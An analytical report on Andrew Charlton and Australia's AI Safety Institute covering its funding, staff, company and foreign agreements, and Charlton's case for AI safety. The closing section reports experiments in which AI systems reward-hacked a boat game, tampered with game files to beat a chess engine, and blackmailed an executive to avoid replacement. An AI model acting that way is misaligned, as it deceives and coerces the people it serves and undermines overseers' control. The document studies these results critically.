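# Andrew Charlton and the Australian AI Safety Institute

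## Charlton's office and the decisions of late 2025

Andrew Charlton is an Australian economist and Labor politician who became Assistant Minister for Science, Technology and the Digital Economy on 13 May 2025. That November, he and his senior minister, Tim Ayres, announced that Australia would set up an AI safety institute. A week later they released the National AI Plan, which brought the government's AI policies into one document. Both men put their names to both announcements, so working out how much Charlton contributed to either takes some care.

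An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models, studies the risks they pose and shares what it learns with ministers, regulators and researchers. The tests, called evaluations, are structured trials of what a model can do and how it behaves. ACS, the professional body for computing in Australia, said Australia was following the example of the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada. The Australian AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It is not a regulator, so it cannot fine a company or order a product off the market.

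"Assistant minister" is the everyday title for what Australian law calls a parliamentary secretary. The law allows no more than 30 ministers and 12 parliamentary secretaries, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Handbook*. Charlton is one of twelve assistant ministers on the official list published when he took office (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2025). Assistant ministers now carry out some duties that once belonged to ministers alone, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Rules governing questions*. They can speak for the government, meet companies and put their names to policy documents, but they cannot commit the government to a major new law or spending program on their own authority. Those decisions go to cabinet, the government's group of senior ministers, whose meetings assistant ministers attend only by invitation. Ayres,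 as Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, is a member of cabinet.

Charlton attends every cabinet meeting because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese appointed him Cabinet Secretary on the same day he made him an assistant minister. As Cabinet Secretary he confirms the agenda, schedules ministers' proposals, advises on the quality of their submissions and authorises the minutes, which senior public servants usually draft. He can also invite ministers from outside cabinet to join a discussion. Capital Brief called his promotion the most unexpected of the reshuffle and noted that the Cabinet Secretary has no formal voice in cabinet but is central to the machinery of government. For AI policy, this role probably matters more than his assistant ministry, because he knows when a proposal is coming, hears the argument over it and approves the record of the decision, though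 Ayres or another minister is responsible for the proposal itself.

Charlton has a doctorate in economics from Oxford and was chief economic adviser to Prime Minister Kevin Rudd from 2007 to 2010, during the global financial crisis. In 2015 he founded AlphaBeta, a consulting and technology firm that Accenture bought in 2020. He has represented Parramatta, in western Sydney, since 2022. Before the 2025 election he was the prime minister's special envoy for cybersecurity and digital resilience. James Riley reported in *Tech and AI* that Charlton, in that role, told an audience at Parliament House that Australia would earn its living in the global digital economy over the coming decades.

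### The announcement of 25 November 2025

Ayres and Charlton announced the institute at a press conference on a Tuesday morning. *Australia to establish AI safety institute* (Sinha, 2025) reported it that day as Ayres's announcement, and the transcript, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources), supports that description. Ayres spoke first and said the institute would operate from his department. He said it would advise the government on gaps in regulation and in its own capabilities, test and monitor AI models and platforms, and work with researchers. It would also cooperate with similar institutes abroad.

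Charlton began by acknowledging Ayres's leadership, then recalled that Australia had promised such an institute at a summit in Seoul in 2024. He said the institute would look for emerging threats and work with departments and agencies to find the best way to reduce them. He wanted a standing capability because AI changes so quickly that rules written that day would be out of date within a year.

Ayres took every question, including several on other subjects, such as the future of an aluminium smelter. He expected the institute to be running early in 2026. He would not give a budget, leaving that to the Treasurer and the Finance Minister in the mid-year budget update. The figure came out a week later and was $29.9 million (all sums here are in Australian dollars). In a radio interview, which the department published as *Interview with Sabra Lane, ABC AM*, Ayres described the institute as part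 of a plan he had promised early in the term, and said he was building on the work of his predecessor, Ed Husic.

The written release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, quotes each minister separately. Ayres called the institute the government's "hub of AI safety expertise" and warned of malign uses of the technology. Charlton opened with productivity and better services, then said the government was working with business, unions and civil society to increase the safe use of AI, before turning to the institute, which he said would work directly with regulators and help to identify future risks. The two differ in emphasis, and press quotations are weak evidence of what a minister privately thinks, but Charlton's emphasis fits the rest of his portfolio, which covers the digital economy as well as science.

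The release said the government would give the institute the capability to ensure that AI companies comply with Australian law. That was more than the institute could deliver alone, and it could be read as a power of enforcement. The ministers were more careful in the Plan a week later, where they said the institute would support existing regulators with independent advice and those regulators would remain responsible for harms in their own fields.

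Most of the specialists ACS quoted were pleased, though several attached conditions. Michael Noetel of the University of Queensland called the decision "an excellent move" but wanted a leader who focused on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day and the companies that build them) and had enough standing in Silicon Valley to negotiate access to those models. His colleague Alexander Saeri said the institute would need money for computing as well as staff, and a mission statement centred on frontier risks. The Australian Council of Trade Unions welcomed "an important first step". The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, said the institute did not make up for Labor's "dithering", and pointed out that Husic, by then out of the ministry, was still publicly calling for a dedicated AI Act.

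The Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering noted in *AI Safety Institute a welcome first step towards seizing our AI opportunity* (2025) that it had recommended such a body the week before, in a report on AI investment. Industry groups and researchers had been asking for an institute for years, so neither minister can claim to have originated the idea.

### The National AI Plan

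The government released the *National AI Plan* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) on 2 December 2025. It had been in development since 2024, according to The New Daily (2025), so the work began before either Ayres or Charlton held his present post. Both men signed the foreword. The Plan has three goals, with three "actions" under each. The table gives the main measures, their funding and the bodies responsible.

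| Goal | Main measures | Money | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the opportunities | National principles for data centres; a stocktake of computing capacity; an "AI Accelerator" round of grants for partnerships between business and researchers; help for investors | Over $362 million in research grants; $47 million for postgraduate scholarships; no figure for the Accelerator round | Research funding councils, the Cooperative Research Centres program, the trade agency Austrade, and the states and territories |
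| Spread the benefits | Advice for small firms and charities; AI training; secure AI tools for public servants and a chief AI officer in every federal agency | $39.9 million for the AI industry, including a larger National AI Centre; $17 million to help small firms adopt AI | National AI Centre, Future Skills Organisation, and the education, employment and finance departments |
| Keep Australians safe | The institute; reviews of privacy, copyright, consumer and health law; a strategy for international engagement on AI | $29.9 million for the institute | The industry, foreign affairs, home affairs, health and Attorney-General's departments, the Treasury, and the medical devices regulator |

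Very little of this money was new. The first four sums in the table come to about $466 million, which the Plan describes as already available or committed. The ministers' joint release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan*, includes only one sum of public money, the $29.9 million for the institute. That makes the institute the clearest new spending commitment of late 2025, although it is small compared with the research grants.

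The larger figures in the Plan include a $1 billion commitment for critical technologies under the National Reconstruction Fund, a government investment body, but AI is only one of the eligible technologies. The Plan also puts the possible scale of data centre investments that companies announced between 2023 and 2025 at more than $100 billion. In their release, the ministers said the government had "catalysed" investments on that scale. Much of that total is still only a possibility. The Plan's largest example, a project by the company Firmus, starts at $4.5 billion and could grow to $73.3 billion.

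The second goal has the most to do with ordinary workplaces. The ministers noted that 29% of organisations in regional Australia were adopting AI, compared with 40% in the cities. They moved the $17 million program for small firms into the National AI Centre, the government's lead body for helping industry use AI. They also promised unions a strong voice in how employers introduce the technology. The measures under this goal are mostly guidance, training and consultation.

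On safety, the Plan relies on existing laws and the regulators who enforce them, with the institute providing technical advice. The ministers wrote that the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

A commentary from the University of Melbourne, *Australia's national AI plan has just been released. Who exactly will benefit?*, called the Plan less specific than those of some other nations and said the test would be whether the government gave substance to its promises. The criticism seems fair, because the Plan's section on measuring success lists sources of data, such as surveys of how many businesses use AI, but sets no targets or dates.

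### Who did what

Ayres was the minister responsible for both the institute and the Plan. The institute belongs to his department, he had promised the Plan by the end of 2025, and he answered for both in public. Charlton signed the Plan with him, joined him in explaining the institute, and promoted both. Their joint signatures don't show which man shaped which measure.

Some of the most contested questions lay outside their portfolio. Michelle Rowland, the Attorney-General, leads the rewrite of the Privacy Act, and her department runs the consultations on copyright and AI. The government had already ruled out a "text and data mining exception", which would have let AI developers copy protected works for training without the owners' permission. Many people involved in the copyright dispute see a split in the ministry, with Rowland and the Arts Minister, Tony Burke, on the side of writers and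 artists, and Ayres and Charlton closer to the technology industry. Labor sources insist the ministers agree on far more than they dispute.

Albanese took a larger role in AI policy in 2026. In July he gave a speech on AI at the University of Sydney, which The Conversation had reported beforehand that the government was presenting as a sign of prime ministerial engagement. He announced an Office of AI to coordinate the national response (The Citizen, *Australia to create Office of AI to shape national artificial intelligence rules*, 2026). A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) observed that the new strategy moved control of AI policy to the prime minister's department. It interpreted the move as a sign of coordination or, "more cynically", as a way to give lobbyists a single point of contact. Albanese also announced the plan for an AI safety regulator in November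 (Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal*, 2026).

In August, a month after control moved, Karen Middleton called Charlton AI's "chief champion within government" in her Inside Story essay *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (2026), while noting that even he put weight on equity. Her description is a journalist's judgement of where he stood and does not show that he took the decisions.

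## What the AI Safety Institute does and whom it works with abroad

The institute opened on 2 June 2026, about six months after Ayres and Charlton announced it. Digital Watch's *Australia launches AI Safety Institute to boost trust in AI adoption* reported that Charlton announced the opening in a speech at an AI summit in Canberra. Ayres had promised the institute for early 2026, but the date slipped. In February the Department of Industry, Science and Resources told Charlton to expect the institute to start work from April, and in March the department promised it for the first half of the year.

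In a November 2025 briefing, now public in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), officials told Ayres that hiring staff and buying computer systems would take several months and that the summer holidays would slow progress. They planned to have in-house testing of frontier models ready by 30 April, which was ambitious because the institute's head did not start until May.

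They addressed that briefing to Ayres and copied in Charlton. In February they sent the next update to Charlton and copied in Ayres. This weakly suggests that Charlton was by then following the institute's progress closely.

### Money, people and powers

The institute has $29.9 million over four years. Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported that $3.5 million of this was for the financial year ending in June 2026, which leaves an average of about $8.8 million a year for the next three years. According to the February briefing, the institute will then receive $7.9 million a year in ongoing funding. That is about a tenth less than in the preceding three years, even before inflation.

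The institute ranks as a branch in the public service, one level below a division, and has four teams. The first watches for new AI capabilities and for harms already occurring. The second tests and researches advanced models. The third advises agencies and regulators, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies. The fourth takes requests from the rest of government and tracks whether the agencies responsible for a risk have acted on it.

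According to the briefing to Charlton, the institute has no statutory powers. It cannot compel a company to hand over a model or an agency to follow its advice. It also does not advise the public directly. The National AI Centre turns the institute's findings into guidance for businesses.

Kate Conroy, a philosopher and air force reservist, is the institute's general manager. She previously worked on rules for AI in the Queensland government and on the ethics of military robotics, and she is still the air force's lead on responsible AI, according to ABC News (2026). In the air force role, she helped introduce an AI system on the Poseidon patrol aircraft that gives the crew information but leaves decisions to them. Her doctorate, from Rutgers University in the United States, covered the theory of knowledge, cognitive science and applied ethics, according to her speaker's biography at ASPI,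 a defence and security think tank.

Michael Noetel had hoped for someone with standing in Silicon Valley. Conroy's career has been in government, defence and universities, so the institute will need other people to supply technical depth and contacts, and some have joined. In *AI Safety Forum*, a speech he gave in Sydney in July 2026, Charlton gave no headcount but said the team included people who had worked at Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. He also announced that Professor Paul Salmon would start that month as the institute's lead for safety science research.

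### Access to the models

Testing a frontier model properly takes more than public access. Testers may want to try the model before release or with some of its safeguards switched off, or ask its developers how they trained it. The institute cannot demand any of this, so it depends on what companies agree to provide.

The government signed its first agreement with a leading AI company, Anthropic, on 1 April 2026, two months before the institute opened. Charlton had helped prepare for it, meeting Anthropic in the United States in August 2025 and discussing the agreement with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at a summit in India in February 2026. Those dates come from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026), papers released under freedom of information law. Officials listed three aims for the ministers' April meeting with Amodei, which were to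 encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia, mark the signing, and stress the need to manage AI's effects on the economy and society, but they did not list access to models.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the institute and has no legal effect. It does not mention testing models before release. Anthropic went further than the signed text in its own announcement, saying it would share what it learned about new capabilities and risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. The plan for joint evaluations rests only on that public statement for now, but officials expected the memorandum to work as a "head agreement", with detailed arrangements on safety possibly to follow.

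Three weeks later, Microsoft signed a similar agreement, also without legal effect but with somewhat more specific safety terms. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Microsoft* (2026) covers exchanges on how to evaluate high-risk capabilities, and research with the institute on people who become emotionally dependent on companion chatbots.

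Britain has been promised better terms than Australia. Google DeepMind has agreed to give the UK AI Security Institute "priority technical access" to its frontier models, according to the UK government. That agreement is not legally binding either, so Britain's advantage rests on the company's promise and their existing working relationship. The UK institute says its regular work includes testing leading systems before their public release.

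### Testing, advice and two research projects

Charlton told the July forum that the institute, in its first month of operations, was already testing frontier models with technical partners. The institute names two such partners, the national science agency CSIRO and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles electronic intelligence and cyber security. Charlton did not name a model the institute had tested or give a result. His claim that the institute was inside the "engine rooms of frontier AI" is hard to reconcile with the modest wording of the company agreements.

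The first of the institute's three goals is testing. The second is to help regulators and agencies respond to risks, since the institute's findings have an effect only if those bodies act on them. The institute distinguishes "upstream" risks, which come from what a model can do and how its developers built it, from "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses the model. For example, if its testers found that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, they could pass the evidence to the medical devices regulator, and the institute would then track the regulator's response.

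The institute's third goal is to shape how other countries and companies develop and govern AI, in ways that serve Australia's interests. It pursues this goal mainly through foreign partnerships.

Charlton described two research projects in July. In the first, the institute is working with the Gradient Institute, an Australian research body, to study the risks that arise when many AI agents interact. An AI agent is a system that plans and takes actions towards a goal with limited supervision. Charlton gave the example of a city where every business uses digital assistants to negotiate contracts, manage deliveries and answer customers. He compared the result to traffic, where gridlock and accidents can happen even if every driver obeys the rules.

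Testing AI agents one at a time isn't enough. Every driver in a city could pass a road test and traffic could still jam, because jams come from how cars affect one another. Similarly, two companies could each test their own purchasing agent and find no fault, yet the agents might push prices up or cancel each other's orders once they interact. Neither company would see or control the whole exchange. This also makes regulation harder, since most regulators look for a firm that has done something wrong, and here there may not be one.

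The project also covers another danger, which spreads more like an infection than a traffic jam. One agent can pass a false statement or a malicious instruction to the next, which may act on it and pass it on again, so a single badly protected agent could cause trouble for many others. The two institutes are developing a framework to help researchers and policymakers understand both kinds of risk. This early work is meant to provide a basis for later tests and rules.

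CSIRO leads the second project, with support from the institute and British partners. It is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and especially how people can oversee and verify capable systems at scale. Nobody can read everything that thousands of agents do in a day, and some of the work may be too difficult for the person checking it. Misalignment, where a system pursues goals its developers did not intend, is more dangerous if nobody can detect it.

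Charlton expected results from CSIRO before the end of 2026. It is not clear whether any had appeared by early December.

The institute's other public output is modest so far. Around its launch, its website listed reports and joint testing exercises that Australia had contributed to, most of them begun before the institute existed. The institute also sponsors the annual forum where Charlton spoke. The UK AI Security Institute published far more over the same months, including an evaluation of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, measurements of how fast such abilities are growing, and a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee.

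A new body with a fraction of the money could not have matched that in six months. But Ayres (2025) promised that the institute would work with "transparency, responsiveness and technical rigour", and outsiders can judge its rigour only when it publishes its methods and findings.

### From Seoul to the agreements with Canada and Britain

Australia made international commitments on AI safety before it set up the institute. At a summit in May 2024, it signed the Seoul Declaration, in which a group of countries pledged to advance the science of AI safety. Australia also promised an institute at the summit, but took 18 months to announce it and just over two years to open it.

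In the meantime, Australia became a founding member of the international network that governments formed in 2024 to link their AI safety institutes. Members did not need to have an institute, and the department took part on Australia's behalf. In November 2025 the department's officials still called it the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but by February 2026 they were using its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name is more accurate, because the members' main common work is on how to measure AI systems, and some members take part through government offices other than safety institutes.

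The joint testing exercises are the most concrete part of that work. Singapore, Japan and the UK led one that examined whether AI models that seem safe in English also follow safety rules in other languages. Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia drew on researchers from CSIRO, the Gradient Institute, the University of New South Wales and two private firms, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. Another exercise examined the risk that AI agents leak data, commit fraud or enable cyber attacks.

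These exercises let a small country learn with few resources, because each member sees how the others design a test. A result that several governments reach together is also harder for a company to dismiss. The exercises show that Australia had people who could do this work before it had an institute, although most of them were outside the public service.

Australia also formed closer ties with individual partners through two agreements in 2026. Charlton told the July forum that Australia had signed both in May, but the one with Canada came earlier. *Australia and Canada partner on safe and trustworthy AI*, by Ayres and Charlton, says that Charlton signed it at the February summit in India. The department published the text on 5 March, and it lists two senior officials as the signatories.

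The Canadian agreement lets the partners exchange information on AI technologies, risks, testing methods and evaluations. They can also run joint research, lend each other staff and study how to deal with deepfakes and other synthetic content, a subject they had already worked on together. They were to write a joint workplan within 180 days of the agreement taking effect, which means by the start of September 2026 at the latest.

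Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026), neither government may use the agreement to share classified information, and they do not intend to share personal information. The agreement creates no legal rights or obligations. Neither government pays the other, and either can leave with six months' notice. In July, Charlton spoke of "shared intelligence" on the risks of advanced AI. With Canada, that can only mean unclassified findings, unless the two governments share classified information through another arrangement.

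Charlton signed the British agreement in Canberra on 25 May 2026 with Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. *Australia and UK partner to strengthen AI safety and security*, by Charlton and Ayres, describes its main terms: the two institutes will share information on emerging capabilities and on good testing practice, do joint research, and support the international network. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* puts more weight on cyber attacks and also raises the possibility of staff exchanges.

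The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) gives the aims of the British agreement but not its legal terms. Governments generally use such memorandums for promises they do not mean to be enforceable, so this one is probably no more binding than the Canadian one. It may still be more useful, because the UK institute has had several years to learn how to test frontier models and negotiate with the companies that make them. The published terms do not oblige Britain to share its access to those models, and the companies might object if it tried.

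### The argument over its size

Most critics of the institute support it and want it to be bigger. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, argued for a budget of up to $100 million a year in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (Pearls and Irritations, April 2026). Three months later, Kimberlee Weatherall, a professor of law at the University of Sydney, asked whether the money was enough and compared it with what other countries spend, in *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (2026). The table combines her figures with Dudley-Nicholson's.

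| Country | Budget of its institute | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | $29.9 million over four years | About $7.5 million |
| Canada | About $50 million over five years | About $10 million |
| Singapore | About $11 million a year | About $11 million |
| United Kingdom | About $120 million a year | About $120 million |

On these figures Britain spends 16 times as much as Australia, the same ratio that Chaney gave. Britain's institute had a chance to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, and Australia's did not, which Chaney put down to funding. She argued that a strong institute would attract researchers, give Australia a say in global standards and bring in business from companies that test and certify AI. It would also make clumsy regulation less likely, she argued, because officials who don't understand a technology tend to err on the side of caution.

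The point about regulation seems right, and it should appeal to people who worry more about lost growth than about AI risk. The link between money and access is less certain. Britain started years earlier and is home to Google DeepMind, and companies may also care about the size of a country's market. The Australian institute had not opened when Chaney was writing in April 2026, so it could not have had an early look at Mythos whatever its budget. But a body with $7.5 million a year will struggle to hire people AI companies also want, or to pay for the computing that serious tests require. Weatherall noted that OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025.

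Specialists largely agree with Chaney that the institute should get more money, though not on the amount. In January 2026 the think tank Good Ancestors surveyed 139 AI safety professionals, and 77% recommended at least $25 million a year, according to Failure First, a website on AI safety. Many of the people in such a survey would benefit from a larger institute, so it is better evidence of opinion in the field than of the right budget.

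At a parliamentary hearing in June 2026, Senator David Pocock asked Ayres why the institute had so much less money than its peers, and why the government had not publicly announced Conroy's appointment. Replying for the government, Ayres called the funding a "substantial investment" and said the institute would "get stronger and better over time". He added that Australia was following the British and Canadian model of putting the institute inside a government department.

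He was right about the model, and that answers critics who see the institute's place in the department as a weakness in itself. His answer on size holds up in a comparison with Canada, whose budget is only about a third larger, but not with Britain. It also fits poorly with a budget that falls after the fourth year. For the institute to grow, the government will have to approve more funding later.

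The institute has little money, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told ABC News that it would have to decide carefully what to focus on. Some experts want it to concentrate on frontier models, and others on present harms such as scams, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Conroy told the July forum that she planned to do both, with attention to the people most vulnerable to harm. Her plan is reasonable in principle, but the institute has four small teams and may do neither well.

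One option would be to choose work that suits a country without frontier AI companies. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) proposed that Australia develop ways to verify international agreements on AI, for example by using a data centre's electricity consumption to detect whether it is training a banned model. Australia has no leading AI company to protect, and it already hosts 21 stations that monitor the world for nuclear tests. The article conceded that China may not see an American ally as neutral. The AI Safety Institute currently has no mandate for such work, though it could contribute to the research without one.

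The institute has no legal authority, and more money would not give it any. The newsletter article *Meet the philosopher tasked with keeping Australians safe from AI* criticised it for having "no real powers", which is accurate, though the British institute also relies on voluntary agreements to get access to models. The government has proposed an AI safety regulator, as iTnews reported in *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. The regulator would enforce the law, while the institute would help to assess models.

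## Charlton's argument about AI risk and public trust

When Charlton announced the institute's opening in June 2026, he spent most of the speech on trust. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, he argued that Australia had the start-ups, land and sunshine to do well from AI, but could still fail because so few Australians trusted the technology. In his view, people will use AI, and tolerate the data centres behind it, only if they trust it. They will trust it only if they believe that the government will protect them and that they will share in the benefits. He therefore argued that safety rules help the industry grow.

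Charlton has varied in how strongly he links safety and innovation, sometimes within the same speech. At the AI Safety Forum in July, he called them partners rather than rivals, but also said that the trade-off between regulation and innovation was smaller than people might think, at least at this stage. In August he told Middleton that safety and opportunity were "fused", and that Australia would succeed in both or in neither. The claim that the trade-off is small is easier to defend, because it allows for some rules that limit innovation.

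### Trust and use

Charlton's evidence comes from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, which covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Only 30% of Australians thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share of any country. About 36% were willing to trust AI, and 78% worried about harmful outcomes.

These figures are good evidence of distrust, but they don't show that distrust stops people from using AI. In the same survey, 55% of Australians said they had benefited from AI, so at least 19% had benefited from it without being willing to trust it. In his *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture* in August, Charlton estimated that Australians were spending $5 billion to $8 billion a year on AI and that this spending was growing by 20% to 40% every quarter. Middleton reported that the government had tried to ban public servants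 from using personal AI accounts for work, but gave up because so many were already doing it.

Trust may matter more for some uses of AI than for others. A person might let a chatbot draft an email but object to AI reading their medical scans or deciding their welfare claim. Much of the economic gain that Charlton hopes for probably depends on these more sensitive uses, and the first step of his argument is more convincing if he limits it to them.

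The second step depends on why Australians are so wary. Charlton thinks they suspect that the profits will go to a few large foreign companies while Australians bear the harm to jobs and privacy and pay higher power bills. He doesn't think they are timid, since they took up smartphones and contactless payments early. His explanation is plausible, but the survey figures he quoted fit unfamiliarity with AI at least as well. Only 24% of Australians had received any training in AI, compared with 39% worldwide, and Australians came last in their interest in learning more. If unfamiliarity is the main cause, training might raise trust more than safety rules would.

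### Data centres and the cost of rules

Charlton's best evidence that lost trust can stop investment comes from data centres. By June, legislators in at least eleven American states had introduced bills to pause or ban new ones. He blamed data centres for sharp price rises in PJM, the largest electricity market in the United States. He also told the podcaster Joe Walker about Ireland, where data centres came to use 15% of the country's electricity and a moratorium around Dublin followed, and about Singapore, which temporarily stopped taking new applications.

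The Australian government published its expectations for data centre developers in March 2026. It wants them to bring their own new renewable power, pay their full share of grid costs, consult local communities and protect the water supply. Some people told Charlton the expectations were too tough and would scare off investors. He replied that they had the logic backwards, because without such rules the industry would spend a decade fighting its neighbours.

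Charlton is probably right about data centres, but his argument doesn't carry over easily to frontier AI. The residents in these disputes were worried about electricity, water and land. A rule about power bills can settle that kind of dispute, but such rules and chatbot safety testing address separate problems.

Some rules do slow investment. In the interview, *Australia's Plan to Turn Compute Into Sovereign AI* (2026), Walker cited estimates from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, that getting a data centre built and powered takes 33 months in Australia, 24 in the United States and 22.5 in the United Arab Emirates. Delay is expensive because the chips are the largest cost and earn nothing until they are running. Charlton answered that investors also value predictability, since a developer who knows the timetable can arrange for the chips to arrive at the end. He wanted approvals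 to be more efficient, but not at the expense of local communities.

That is a reasonable position, though it means accepting that some investors may go elsewhere. Charlton thinks Australia can be choosy, "up to a point", because it offers energy, land and political stability. In August he put the pipeline of data centre investment at well over $150 billion, so the expectations have not obviously scared investors away. But companies may never build some of those projects, and nobody knows how large the pipeline would be under looser rules.

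Copyright is a harder case for Charlton. The government wants AI developers to pay for the Australian work they train on. Walker told Charlton that copyright law largely blocks large-scale training in Australia, and in a later episode, *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*, Walker called the issue a red line for AI companies. Charlton pointed out that some Australian firms already train models on data they have licensed. Still, the policy is meant to protect artists and writers, and the government seems willing to lose some investment to do so, which may well be the right trade-off.

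### Build or rent

In June Charlton also said that Australia had to choose between building a world-class AI industry and permanently renting the technology from abroad. The choice is connected to trust because he thinks Australians resent seeing the value leave the country.

Charlton bases his economic case on how frontier AI companies use the money customers pay them. He estimated that about 5 cents of each dollar buys electricity and 10 cents pays for the data centre's building, cooling and power equipment. Another 35 to 45 cents pays for chips and other computing equipment. The remaining 40 to 50 cents covers staff, software, the development of new models and any return to investors. A country that only supplies power and buildings is therefore competing for about 15 cents of each dollar.

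Charlton also makes a security argument. He told Walker that within ten years AI could matter to the economy at least as much as oil does, and that Australia would be exposed if it imported all its AI. As an example, Walker cited the US government's decision in June to stop Anthropic from supplying its Fable 5 model to foreigners.

Australia could not realistically build a rival to the leading American models. In *Compute in Australia*, Walker (2026) cited an estimate that a coalition of middle powers would need US$500 billion over four years to do so, about 12 times Australia's annual defence budget. Charlton said Australia's clusters contain advanced chips in the low thousands, while one large American data centre has tens of thousands. He also warned against building models for their own sake, saying Australia could build a public version of Facebook "and no one would use it".

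Charlton praised Harrison AI, an Australian company whose radiology model is used in hospitals around the world. He expects other firms to adapt open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. He also wants companies that build data centres in Australia to offer computing power to local researchers and start-ups on favourable terms.

By August he had softened the choice. He said in the lecture that Australia should not choose between adopting AI and owning it, and he described national control to Walker as a spectrum. A model that Australians build, own and run is at one end, and a foreign company's model running in a data centre in Australia is towards the other. This is more accurate than the June version, since in any likely future Australia will build some AI and rent the rest. Charlton has not offered evidence that Australians would trust a system more because it was Australian.

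### The two horizons

In July, Charlton divided AI safety into two "horizons". The first covers everyday harms, such as a chatbot that is unsafe for children, a faulty medical device, harmful surveillance of workers, or an automated welfare decision that nobody can explain. He regards handling these as familiar work for consumer protection and other existing regulation.

The second covers frontier risks, including AI agents that act with little human oversight, the spread of dangerous biological knowledge, chatbots that influence what millions of people believe, and above all misalignment. He argued that governments have to act on incomplete evidence about these risks, because by the time the evidence is undeniable it may be too late to get ahead of the problem.

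This is a good argument for preparing early. Australia took two years to open its institute after promising one, so a government that waited for proof would start badly behind. The argument is less useful for deciding how much to spend or which restrictions to impose, because the same reasoning could justify early action against almost any feared harm. Testing avoids much of this problem because it costs little compared with the possible harm and produces some of the missing evidence.

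Charlton went beyond testing and said that unaligned AI systems should not enter critical infrastructure, noting that no aircraft may fly without a certificate of airworthiness. But the institute cannot keep a model out of a power grid the way an aviation authority can ground an aircraft, and in the same speech Charlton defended leaving enforcement to existing regulators.

### Three examples of misalignment

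Charlton used three experiments to show that misalignment was "not science fiction". The oldest comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described training an AI system to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward was the game's score, which came from hitting targets along the course, not from finishing the race. The system found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared.

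Charlton's account was accurate, except that he said the boat scored higher than "any human player". OpenAI reported that the boat scored on average 20% higher than human players, so the best human player may have done better.

His second example was a study by Palisade Research, an American AI safety group. In early 2025 Palisade asked seven models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them, and gave them access to the computer system running the game. TIME reported that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. None of the other five models tried without hints from the researchers, and two of them, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, which were newer than o1-preview, did not cheat at all.

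Charlton said one leading model reasoned its way to cheating "in dozens of games". That is a fair count of attempts, since Palisade ran hundreds of games with each model, but he did not mention how rarely the cheating worked or that newer models had behaved better. He also said nobody had suggested cheating. Nobody told o1-preview to cheat, but the researchers thought that calling the opponent "powerful" in the instructions might have been enough to prompt it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish*.

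The third and most alarming example is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025), in which researchers gave 16 models the role of an email agent at a fictional company. In the main version, they told the model to serve American interests. The model then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction and would replace it that afternoon with a model that had the opposite goal, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. The researchers ran this 100 times with each model, then tried a version in which the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities.

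| Model | Blackmail rate with conflicting goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail rate with a threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |

The 96% blackmail rate Charlton cited is the highest in the study, and it applies to two models in the harsher version of the test. He did not mention the conflict of goals. When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

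Charlton said that the simulation was "deliberately engineered" but did not explain to what extent. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They also ruled out honest alternatives, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. The 96% figure measures behaviour under these conditions, so it is a poor guide to how often an office assistant would resort to blackmail.

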